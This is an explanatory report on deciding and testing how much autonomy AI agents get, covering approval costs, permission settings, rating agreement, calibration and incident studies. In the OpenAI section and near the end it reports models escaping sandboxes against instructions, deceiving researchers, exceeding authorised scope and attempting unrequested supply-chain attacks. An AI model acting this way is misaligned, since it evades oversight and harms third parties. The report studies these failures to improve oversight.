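Holding back an agent that is in fact safe also costs money, although incident databases don't record the loss. If staff time costs $25 an hour, approving every small refund costs about $11,000 a year. At the trial's upper limit, employees who catch 80% of errors would save the shop about $780 in wrong payments. They could save more by spending that time on large refunds. In the earlier example, staff wrongly approved one $600 refund a month, so halving that error would save $3,600 a year.

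The calculation changes if the agent's spending can also run out of control. If that happened once in 100,000 refunds, it would cost about $7,800 a year, and approval might prevent nearly all of it. The case for approval would then depend mostly on an event that a six-week trial would probably miss. A reviewer who thinks this is plausible could reasonably keep approval or, better, look for a cheaper way to stop runaway spending, such as an hourly limit.

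Anthropic argues that people give agents less autonomy than the models can handle, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is decent evidence that closer supervision wasn't needed to get the work done, but weaker evidence about safety, because an agent can cause damage while completing a task.

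### Does a new model cancel the evidence?

Under Zeltser's scheme, a significant change of model reopens the decision to grant autonomy, because the agent earned its autonomy with the old model. Read strictly, the scheme would require another six-week trial for the refund agent. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 11 weeks later. If a shop adopted both versions and repeated the trial each time, its agent would need approval to act for more than half the time between the two releases.

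A company that stays with the old model to preserve its record also forgoes any improvements in the new one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports, for example, that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

Nobody should assume that the improvement will continue in later versions. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at this same skill. It may have improved on GPT-6 Astra and still missed OpenAI's target, but a customer couldn't have relied on the earlier result.

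Even a routine upgrade can greatly increase a system's capability. OpenAI had treated GPT-6 Sol as High in cyber ability. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the successor model, GPT-6.2 Sol, reached the Critical level at the same price, so a company could not have noticed the change from its bill alone.

Some of the shop's evidence still applies after an upgrade. The share of planted errors that employees catch depends mainly on the employees, and the spending limits work the same way with any model. But the shop loses its estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. It could lock the model version in its settings, compare the two models on old refunds, and then run a shorter supervised trial. This is probably enough for $30 refunds, but the full trial is worth the delay for an agent that can delete a production database.

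### Autonomy that nobody granted

A decision record only helps if it matches the agent's settings, and in coding agents the settings tend to loosen. Anthropic's February study found that experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. By June, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks altogether. (The February figures compare users by experience and the June figure covers all of them, so the two don't give a growth rate.)

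The standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt are often broader than they look. Only 5% of users allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Anthropic regards these rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything, because an agent can write nearly any action as a Python script. An engineer who writes such a rule may think she has only approved some tests.

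These rules can also cause a demotion to reduce oversight. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that it can check every command they would have allowed, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer who switches from auto mode to "manual approval" as a precaution could therefore let Python commands run unchecked.

A new model can increase autonomy even if the settings stay the same, because how often the system stops for clarification depends partly on the model. Claude Code stops for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If a successor stopped half as often under the same settings, people would take part in fewer decisions.

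Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. They interrupt it more often than new users do. The company concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, rather than require approval of every action.

People stopped so few dangerous commands in the tester study that the argument against compulsory approval is strong. The interruptions are weaker evidence that the alternative works. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have done so.

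A company can look for unapproved growth in autonomy by comparing its records with the actual settings every month. It should count the sessions in each mode, list the standing permission rules, and check which model version is running. If a quarter of sessions bypass approval and the records don't show that this was authorized, the company can reasonably either enforce the old level or assess the new one and record it.

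### Withdrawals and restarts at OpenAI

OpenAI has withdrawn autonomy several times. The first case involved a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using the model internally told it to post some results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results publicly. Earlier, less persistent models had given up at that point, so the sandbox had seemed adequate.

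After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor follows a whole session, whereas older controls judged one action at a time. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

The published evidence for this return was thin. OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity, but it gave no counts. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so the replay couldn't show how well they handle new ones.

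The severity judgements are also open to question. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. The command timed out, so nothing happened. The damage would have stayed on one machine, which supports a low rating, but a rating should not depend on the command failing by luck.

OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the "several weeks" since access returned. Without the number of sessions, a reader can't turn this into a rate. The evidence was reasonable grounds for a limited return under close watch, because OpenAI could reverse that decision quickly, but would not have justified a general release.

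The break-in at Hugging Face that same month led to a wider pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment". Naming the kind of evidence before the restart is good practice, though OpenAI set no threshold for it. OpenAI wrote that meeting its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

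In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got onto the internet from a training environment and reached another company's chatbot. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake for the 20th. If 2 September is correct, OpenAI took 18 days to pause.

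OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, and this time it published more. It had set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed the software and tightened its network. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may remain. A day earlier, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had announced that they had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

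OpenAI also gave its most capable models less authority when it restarted, and they now train without internet access. Limiting what a model can reach is generally safer than relying on a monitor to detect misbehaviour in time. But the environment that failed in September was already supposed to have no internet access, so the new rule adds less protection than the repairs and attack tests, which need repeating whenever the models improve.

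OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached customers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a milder explanation from OpenAI, which said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done. A model with these faults is a poor candidate for more autonomy even if it is very capable, because people who no longer approve each action depend on its reports.

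OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later with wider monitoring and stricter filters. It is the company's first public model to reach the High level for speeding up AI research. Accounts by Bloomberg and InfoCity describe better documents, higher benchmark scores and lower costs, but give no test results for either of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. A customer who wants to give GPT-6.2 more autonomy should first look for those results in OpenAI's safety documents. If they aren't there, the customer can give the model some of the customer's own tasks, set limits that get in the way of completing them, and compare the agent's report with its activity log.

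## Whether different reviewers give the same rating

Rating a step-up takes judgement, so two managers might rate it differently from the same facts. If a rating depends on who assigned it, it can't track risk well, because the risk is the same whoever rates it.

Suppose two reviewers rate the same 100 step-ups as "high" or "not high" and disagree on 15 of them. One of them is wrong about each of those 15. If only step-ups rated "high" go to the company's review board, whether the board reviews those 15 depends on which reviewer is assigned to them. The ratings the reviewers agree on may also be wrong, since both may make the same mistake.

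### A rating exercise

An organisation can measure agreement with a set of written cases, each describing one step-up on a page. Some of the cases should come in pairs that differ in one fact. The refund shop could use these:

| Fact that differs | First version | Second version | Should the rating change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose login pays | The employee's | The agent's own | Yes |
| Timing of payment | The shop holds each refund for a day | The agent pays at once | At least the score for reversibility should |
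| Model | The one used in the trial | A much stronger replacement | Yes, if the form is supposed to catch capability step-ups |
| Product name | Refund Helper | Autonomous Refund Engine | No |

The organiser mixes the versions in with other cases so that reviewers don't compare them side by side. Each reviewer rates every case alone, without knowing the expected answer, the other reviewers' ratings, who wants the step approved or how much money it would save. About six weeks later, the reviewers rate the same cases again in a new order, without seeing their earlier ratings. A reviewer whose ratings often change between the two rounds is unlikely to agree reliably with other reviewers.

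CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a pilot that is a good template for testing whether reviewers agree. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, was trying out a new method for deciding how urgently to fix them. Six analysts rated nine flaws from the perspectives of both the software's supplier and an organisation using it, and wrote down the evidence for each answer. They worked from identical information sheets because, in earlier informal tests, people who disagreed about a result had often disagreed about what the situation was. A company could add a second round in which reviewers gather the facts themselves, to see how much disagreement that adds.

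CERT/CC's analysts then met to discuss their differences, and CERT/CC calculated agreement after the meeting. A company should also calculate agreement before its reviewers meet, because a discussion can bring their ratings closer without making the form any clearer.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the two reviewers' 100 ratings look like this:

| | Reviewer B: high | Reviewer B: not high | Total |
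|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: high | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Reviewer A: not high | 8 | 75 | 83 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 10 + 75 = 85 of the 100 cases, so their raw agreement is 85%. But they would agree on some cases by chance. Reviewer A rates 17% of cases high and reviewer B rates 18% high. If their ratings were independent, both would choose "high" in 0.17 × 0.18 ≈ 3% of cases and "not high" in 0.83 × 0.82 ≈ 68%, so they would agree about 71% of the time.

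Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The 85% agreement overstates how consistent the reviewers are because high ratings are rare. If reviewer A had written "not high" on every form without reading the cases, she would still have agreed with reviewer B on 82 of them, but kappa would be 0. The reviewers also agreed much less often on the cases that matter most. At least one of them rated 25 cases high, and both rated only 10 of those high.

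Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers had agreed on 42 high cases and 43 others, and split 7 and 8 on the rest as before, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. A company that fills its exercise with alarming cases may therefore get a higher kappa than its reviewers would in ordinary work. It should publish the whole table along with kappa.

Kappa is undefined when both reviewers give every case the same single label, because the agreement expected by chance is then 100%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against reading an undefined kappa as perfect agreement. Kappa could easily be undefined for ARC's tiers, because ARC's rules put most combinations of scores in the high tier. A test of ARC should therefore compare the twelve separate scores as well as the tiers.

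Small rating exercises give very imprecise estimates of agreement. With 100 cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.25 to 0.7 around the kappa of 0.48. With 30 cases, the range runs from near zero to about 0.9. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates how ready various AI governance mechanisms are for use, reports a weighted kappa of 0.74 between two people who rated seven of the mechanisms. One more matching answer would have raised it to 0.87.

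### Near misses on an ordered scale

Ordinary kappa treats "low" against "high" as no worse than "medium" against "high". Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. Suppose the two reviewers had used three labels for the same 100 cases:

| | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| A: medium | 8 | 17 | 7 |
| A: high | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The two reviewers' ratings differ by one step in 31 cases and by two steps in 2. With linear weights, a one-step difference counts as 0.5 and a two-step difference as 1, so the total disagreement is 31 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 17.5. Unrelated ratings with the same totals would give about 39.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 17.5/39.5, or about 0.56. With quadratic weights, a one-step difference counts as 0.25 and kappa is 0.66. Without weights, kappa is 0.46.

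On a commonly used scale, 0.46 and 0.56 both count as "moderate" agreement and 0.66 as "substantial". Reviewers should therefore choose the weights before they see the ratings, as *Beyond Training* did. A weighted figure can still hide the disagreement that matters most in practice. If the review board sees only high-rated steps, distinguishing medium from high matters far more than distinguishing low from medium, and the relevant kappa is the 0.48 from the first table.

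### Agreement on AI ratings

Liu and colleagues call ARC "repeatable", but they report no test in which two people score the same agent. They list subjective scoring among its limitations and acknowledge that users' interpretations can lead to different results. The other agent-scoring methods discussed earlier also seem to have no published agreement test. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) sets a target, a kappa above 0.75 for experts who code how automated a system is, but leaves the data collection to future work.

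Different reviewers can give very similar ratings of autonomy. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers read what 67 developers had written about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, and sorted the answers into five levels. The researchers' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.94. In Wang and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about as well when they sorted AI incidents into low and high autonomy.

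Agreement is lower when people have to judge how good a safeguard or an agent is. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors each gave 30 scores, from 0 to 3, for the strength of security controls. Their scores matched in 60% of cases and were within one point in 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Most disagreements arose where a document described a control but the assessors had no concrete evidence to inspect, such as a settings file. A rating form can reduce this problem by stating what counts as evidence. For example, it might require a log of approvals to support the claim "An employee approves each refund."

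The lowest figure comes from *MedSkillAudit* (2026), whose rubric is the closest of these to an agent risk form. Two experts audited 75 "skills", or add-on abilities, for medical research agents. They reached the same verdict on 28 of them (37.3%), with a linearly weighted kappa of 0.27. The experts had no shared examples to calibrate their scores, so a company that trains its reviewers on examples might do better. Without that training, a company using a new form should expect results closer to these than to the 0.94 for autonomy levels.

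### How consistently people score software flaws

The best evidence on this kind of form comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. Like the agent rubrics, it has a short list of questions, such as how an attacker reaches the flaw and whether a user must do something first. A formula turns the eight answers into a score from 0 to 10, and each score has a label, from "none" to "critical".

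Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four written cases each. On one common type of web flaw, 58% answered that the attack requires a user to take part, and most of the rest answered that it doesn't. The official examples settle this point, but many participants apparently didn't know them. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw's effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, for all five flaws where the researchers examined this question. Agreement was barely above what random answers would give.

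Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their cases again, and 68% of them gave at least one case a different severity label. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The near-even split suggests that participants hadn't become stricter or more lenient overall.

Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called troublesome, so these figures probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS is on an average flaw. But reviewers of increases in an AI system's autonomy or capability also spend most of their time on cases that are hard to classify.

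Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, yet about 30% of participants had never read them. This is a reason to put worked examples on the form, next to the question they explain. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a low score, because the honest answers gave a result that seemed too high. A reviewer who knows that a "high" rating will delay a launch has an even stronger reason to choose answers to fit the rating they want.

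Organisations also disagree with one another, as individuals do. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with those from software vendors, researchers and others. The two scores for the same flaw differed in 26,931 of 43,997 cases (61%). When vendors disagreed with the NVD, they tended to give higher scores, although one might expect them to play down flaws in their own products.

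The odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the outside body published its score first as when the NVD did. One plausible reason is that some outside bodies follow the NVD's score once they can see it. If so, agreement between published scores partly reflects copying, so reviewers in the rating exercise shouldn't see each other's answers.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate. A flaw may be less dangerous in one supplier's version of a program because that supplier turns on a protective feature that another leaves off. Two companies could likewise have good reasons to rate the same agent differently if one caps its refunds at $50 and the other doesn't. Such differences explain less of the inconsistency within a single organisation's answers. Among 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and products, Microsoft's answers varied within 75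 groups and the NVD's within 62. The descriptions may be templates that leave out real differences between flaws, in which case some of that variation is not a mistake.

In CERT/CC's pilot, agreement depended on the kind of question. Measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, it was 0.81 on whether anyone was already exploiting a flaw but only 0.12 on how badly the flaw could affect people's safety. For the final decisions, it was 0.23 in the supplier's role and 0.30 in the user's. The supplier figure understates how close the analysts were, because Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the labels and no two analysts' supplier decisions were ever more than one step apart. But five of the six analysts had written the method, so people new to it would probably agree less.

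CERT/CC used the results to make about ten changes. It clarified definitions, added advice on judging safety, and dropped a question about the value of the supplier's products because it saw no clear way to fix the question. It didn't repeat the test, so the pilot doesn't show whether the changes worked.

### AI models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of cases consistently, but that consistency can be misleading. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses internal work records, including Slack messages, and a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL4, or "leads", the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.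 In August, 26% of the work was at that level, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Neither news report compares the ratings with human ones, so it is unclear whether Anthropic did. Such a comparison would be feasible, since people agree well on autonomy levels. Staff could rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic should also have the same model rate February's and August's records, because a change of rater could otherwise look like a change in the work.

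Having one model rate a case several times doesn't replace comparing different reviewers. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare agents, has an AI judge vote three times on each pass-or-fail question and takes the majority, which reduces random errors. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of cases, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if a model always believes a document that claims "a person approves every action", and the claim is false in 10% of cases, all three votes will be wrong on those cases, and the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. Kappa between the votes could be 1, which means perfect agreement. Using a model from another developer may help, although two models trained on similar text can share the same weakness.

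Comparing AI ratings with human ratings is more informative. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of classroom chatbots, compared 232 pairs of human and AI ratings on a four-point scale and found that 76.7% matched exactly, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.81. In the first round of calibration, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the criterion, so a single overall figure would have hidden the criterion with the least agreement.

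Human raters also need to agree with each other. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, reports agreement between two people alongside agreement between each person and an AI judge. On some criteria, the judge matched the agreed reference answers better than the human raters did on average. Human agreement is still not a sufficient standard by itself. *MedSkillAudit* proposes treating an automated rater as credible for first-pass reviews if it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but its experts had a kappa of only 0.27. A company whose experts agree this little should fix its rating form before asking a model to fill it in.

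## Whether higher ratings go with more harm

A company also has to compare its ratings with the harm that followed, because two reviewers can agree on every rating and both be wrong. The comparison tests discrimination, which is whether cases rated higher are followed by more harm, and calibration, which is whether the amount of harm matches the amount given in the rating. Ratings can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

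### The right order with the wrong amounts

Suppose a company defines each tier by the harms it expects per 10,000 runs, where a run is one task that an agent carries out, such as one refund. After a year, its records look like this:

| Tier | Harms expected per 10,000 runs | Runs | Harms | Harms observed per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 400,000 | 120 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 200,000 | 180 | 9 |
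| High | 10 | 50,000 | 150 | 30 |

Harm per run rises steeply with each higher tier, so the ratings do distinguish more harmful deployments from less harmful ones. Medium-rated deployments did the most harm in total, but they ran four times as often as high-rated ones. The ratings are badly calibrated, because deployments in every tier did three times as much harm as the tier's definition states.

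A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run comes from a higher tier than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Useless ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. This company's ratings score 0.71, because much of the harm comes from the low and medium tiers, where most runs are.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. The company can redefine "low" as 3 harms per 10,000 runs and leave the form alone. If the harm rate had been 7 per 10,000 runs in all three tiers, the company could still correct the definitions, but the form would need different questions to help it decide which step needs a trial. ARC's tiers have no harm rate attached, so a company that uses them can test only their discrimination.

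### When safeguards hide the difference

A rating normally decides which safeguards a deployment gets, and this can spoil the comparison. Suppose low-rated deployments get no extra safeguards and make 2 harmful errors per 10,000 runs. High-rated ones get approval steps and spending limits, and they also do 2 harms per 10,000. The rating may have worked perfectly or it may be empty:

| Is the rating informative? | Do the safeguards work? | Errors per 10,000 runs in the high tier | Share stopped | Harms per 10,000 runs |
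|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| No | No | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 0% | 20 |

Equal harm in the high and low tiers means either that the rating and the safeguards both work, which is the best case, or that neither does, which is the worst. If the safeguards work but the rating doesn't track risk, systems in the high tier do less harm than those in the low tier, and a reader might conclude that the form's scale is reversed.

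The company can tell these cases apart if it records inherent and residual ratings separately and checks each against a different count. Higher inherent ratings should go with more errors, including those a safeguard stopped, and higher residual ratings with more harm that got through. For the refund agent, these counts are the wrong refunds it prepares and the wrong refunds it pays. The log would show 18 stopped errors per 10,000 runs in the first row of the table and none in the second. The log misses errors that nobody noticed, so the company still needs to plant errors to find out how many go unnoticed.

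Srivastava and Sah put the same separation into a formula:

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average cost of a harm. In the paper's invented example, a lender's system handles 1,000 applications a month, fails on 3% of them, and loses $50,000 each time a failure does harm. With almost no human review, 85% of failures lead to harm, or 25.5 harms a month. When people review the larger loans, 15% of failures lead to harm, or 4.5 a month. Only the residual rating should differ between the two cases.

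The formula assumes that P(F) doesn't depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah point out that a company may test its most automated systems harder, which would make automation look safer than it is. This is another case of the masking problem, in which the extra testing is the safeguard that hides the risk.

Separate records don't help much if every high-rated deployment has the same safeguards and no low-rated one has any, because the company can't tell how much the safeguards reduce harm. Removing them from the high tier to find out would be reckless, but the company could add them to a random half of the low-rated deployments. If harm in that half falls from 2 per 10,000 to 0.2, the safeguards stop about 90% of errors, and the high tier's 2 harms per 10,000 imply about 20 errors. This assumes that the safeguards work equally well in both tiers, which may overestimate them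 in the high tier if errors there are harder to spot.

### Five ways to test a rating

These methods run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Method | Data needed | Main bias | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind rating of past steps | Descriptions from before launch; later harm and exposure | Steps that the company refused have no outcome | Protecting customers and staff who appear in the records |
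| Forecasts registered before launch | A dated probability for a defined harm and period; an outcome count by someone else | A high forecast leads to safeguards that prevent the harm | No launching a dangerous step to score a forecast |
| Known groups | Systems that differ in risk on other evidence; the same test for each | The groups differ in other ways too | Dangerous behaviour only in simulation |
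| Staggered rollout in random order | Harm and exposure for each team in each month | Few teams; habits spread between them | The step must be acceptable for every team |
| Random assignment of autonomy | The level each run received; equally careful audits at both levels | People notice the change and adapt | Only harm that the company can reverse and compensate |

For a blind review, the company might take 40 past step-ups that did harm and 160 that didn't, and give reviewers only the descriptions written before launch. If they rate 24 of the harmful steps high (60%) and 48 of the harmless ones (30%), the form discriminates to some extent. The exercise can't test the form's calibration, because the share of high-rated steps that did harm, here a third, depends on the company's choice of four harmless steps for every harmful one. Reviewers who remember the accidents can't take part, which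 may rule out everyone at a small company. The company has also probably refused some of the steps that looked worst, and leaving them out can make a good form look weak.

Reviewers should record their forecasts before each launch so that hindsight can't influence them. Each forecast is the probability of a defined harm, such as a loss above $1,000 within six months. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes (1 for harm, 0 for none), so lower is better. If 10 of 100 launches do harm, a reviewer who said 10% every time scores 0.090. A second reviewer says 40% for 15 launches, six of which do harm, and 5% for the other 85, four of which do. She scores 0.074. Both reviewers are well calibrated, but only the second reviewer's forecasts show which launches are riskier, so the company can use them to decide where to put its safeguards.

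A manager who reads a 40% forecast of harm may add an approval step that prevents the harm, and the forecast then looks too high even if it was sound. The reviewer should therefore record two forecasts, one for a launch with the extra safeguards and one for a launch without them. The company then scores the one that matches what it did.

In a staggered rollout, every team gets the new autonomy level, but a random draw decides when. A company with twelve support teams could switch three of them each month. While some teams are still waiting, it can compare them with those that have switched, and a rush of Christmas returns would affect both groups. With only twelve teams, one careless team can distort the result, and introducing a new model halfway through would alter the change being tested.

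For companies that can't randomise, Srivastava and Sah suggest comparing runs on either side of a cut-off for human review. After its step-up, the refund shop could compare refunds of $45 to $49.99, which need no approval, with refunds of $50 to $54.99, which an employee must approve. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, until customers learn about the limit and start asking for $49.

Random assignment, such as the earlier idea of paying a random half of small refunds without approval, avoids most of these problems. To test the rating as well as the effect of removing approval, the shop has to randomise within each tier. Suppose it rates refunds for damaged goods low-risk and refunds for missing parcels high-risk. If removing approval raises wrong payments from 2 to 3 per 10,000 for damaged goods and from 2 to 12 per 10,000 for missing parcels, the higher rating went with more added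 harm, and safeguards can't have masked the difference. The auditors should not know which refunds an employee approved, because they may check the unapproved ones more closely. Nobody should run this experiment with database deletions or medical advice.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Serious harm is rare, so even a well-designed comparison may be too small. To detect a difference between two harm rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about this many runs:

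n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists). To distinguish a rate of 2 harms per 10,000 runs from a rate of 4, n must be about 118,000 runs in each group. A study of that size would have, on average, about 24 harms in one group and 47 in the other.

The refund agent handles about 78,000 small refunds a year, so the shop would need three years to fill both groups. Its supplier would replace the model several times before then. Testing a rating takes even more runs. If the shop randomises approval in two tiers, and removing approval raises harm from 2 to 4 per 10,000 runs in one tier but has no effect in the other, the shop needs about 785,000 runs to detect the difference.

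These figures treat runs as independent. If runs come in clusters of m, with correlation r between runs in the same cluster, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. If each team is a cluster of 1,000 runs, a correlation of only 0.001 roughly doubles the requirement, from 118,000 runs per group to about 236,000.

A company needs far fewer runs if it counts errors instead of harms. Telling an error rate of 2% from one of 4% takes only about 1,140 runs per group. A reviewer could reasonably start by counting errors, as long as higher error rates go with more harm. They may not, because the most common errors in a refund queue might be small ones that employees always catch.

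### A design for 500 incidents

In *Quantifying Automation Risk*, published in February 2026, Srivastava and Sah also describe the data needed to study automation and harm. They ask for more than 500 incidents from several industries, at least 75 of them at low automation, which should give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm. Experts, rather than a keyword search, should code the automation level, and their agreement should meet the kappa target of 0.75 mentioned earlier. The study also needs losses in comparable units and, as a denominator, the population of deployments that the incidents came from.

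Two collections described earlier already meet some of these requirements:

| Requirement | Kumar and colleagues, main population | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 incidents | 336 | 695 |
| At least 75 at low automation | 108 assistants and approval-gated agents | 453 |
| Kappa above 0.75 | Not measured | 0.95 |
| Denominators | None | None |

Researchers can evidently collect enough incidents and code them consistently. Public sources lack the denominators needed to calculate rates, and Srivastava and Sah recommend getting audit data directly from the organisations that deploy the systems. They also want records of near misses, which aviation has long collected through NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. But Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, these voluntary reports can't show how often events happen.

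High-automation deployments may also differ from others in unrecorded ways, such as how willing the owner is to take risks. Srivastava and Sah propose reporting how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. For a harm ratio RR, the figure is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If highly automated systems did three times as much harm as others, the hidden factor would have to be linked to both automation and harm by a ratio of at least 5.4. That would be fairly reassuring, but it wouldn't account for incidents that never became public.

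Srivastava and Sah have not run this study, so they don't know how fast harm rises with automation, whether it rises smoothly or jumps at some level, or whether organisations tend to automate higher-stakes work. In their one real case, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and they infer from this loss that its software deployment had a 98% chance of failing. That precise figure is misleading because a single loss can't establish the chance of failure, and the firm could have lost the same amount that day if the chance had been 10%.

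The design also tests automation levels, not risk ratings. If it found that harm rose steeply with automation, a good form would need a question about autonomy. ARC already has one, but the answer often doesn't change the tier. To test a form, researchers would have to fill it in for the same deployments and compare the resulting tiers with the harm.

### Astra and Sol as known groups

A known-groups check needs no customer data, so outsiders can run one now. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are suitable because OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyberattacks and Sol below that level.

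Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, ran both models through simulated cyber tests for AISI with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. They counted how often a model went outside its task and tried to get malicious code into someone else's open-source project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did this, though it ran on fewer scenarios.

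Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the difference between Astra's and Sol's rates. The testers ran each scenario five times, so the runs weren't independent. But even if each of the roughly 90 scenarios counted only once, Astra's rate would plausibly lie between 21% and 39% and Sol's between 3% and 13%.

The model with the higher label therefore had the higher rate of unrequested attacks. This is weak support for the label, because with only two models a meaningless label would match this order by chance half the time. The label also concerns what a model can do, while the test measured what it did without being asked. And OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never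 did.

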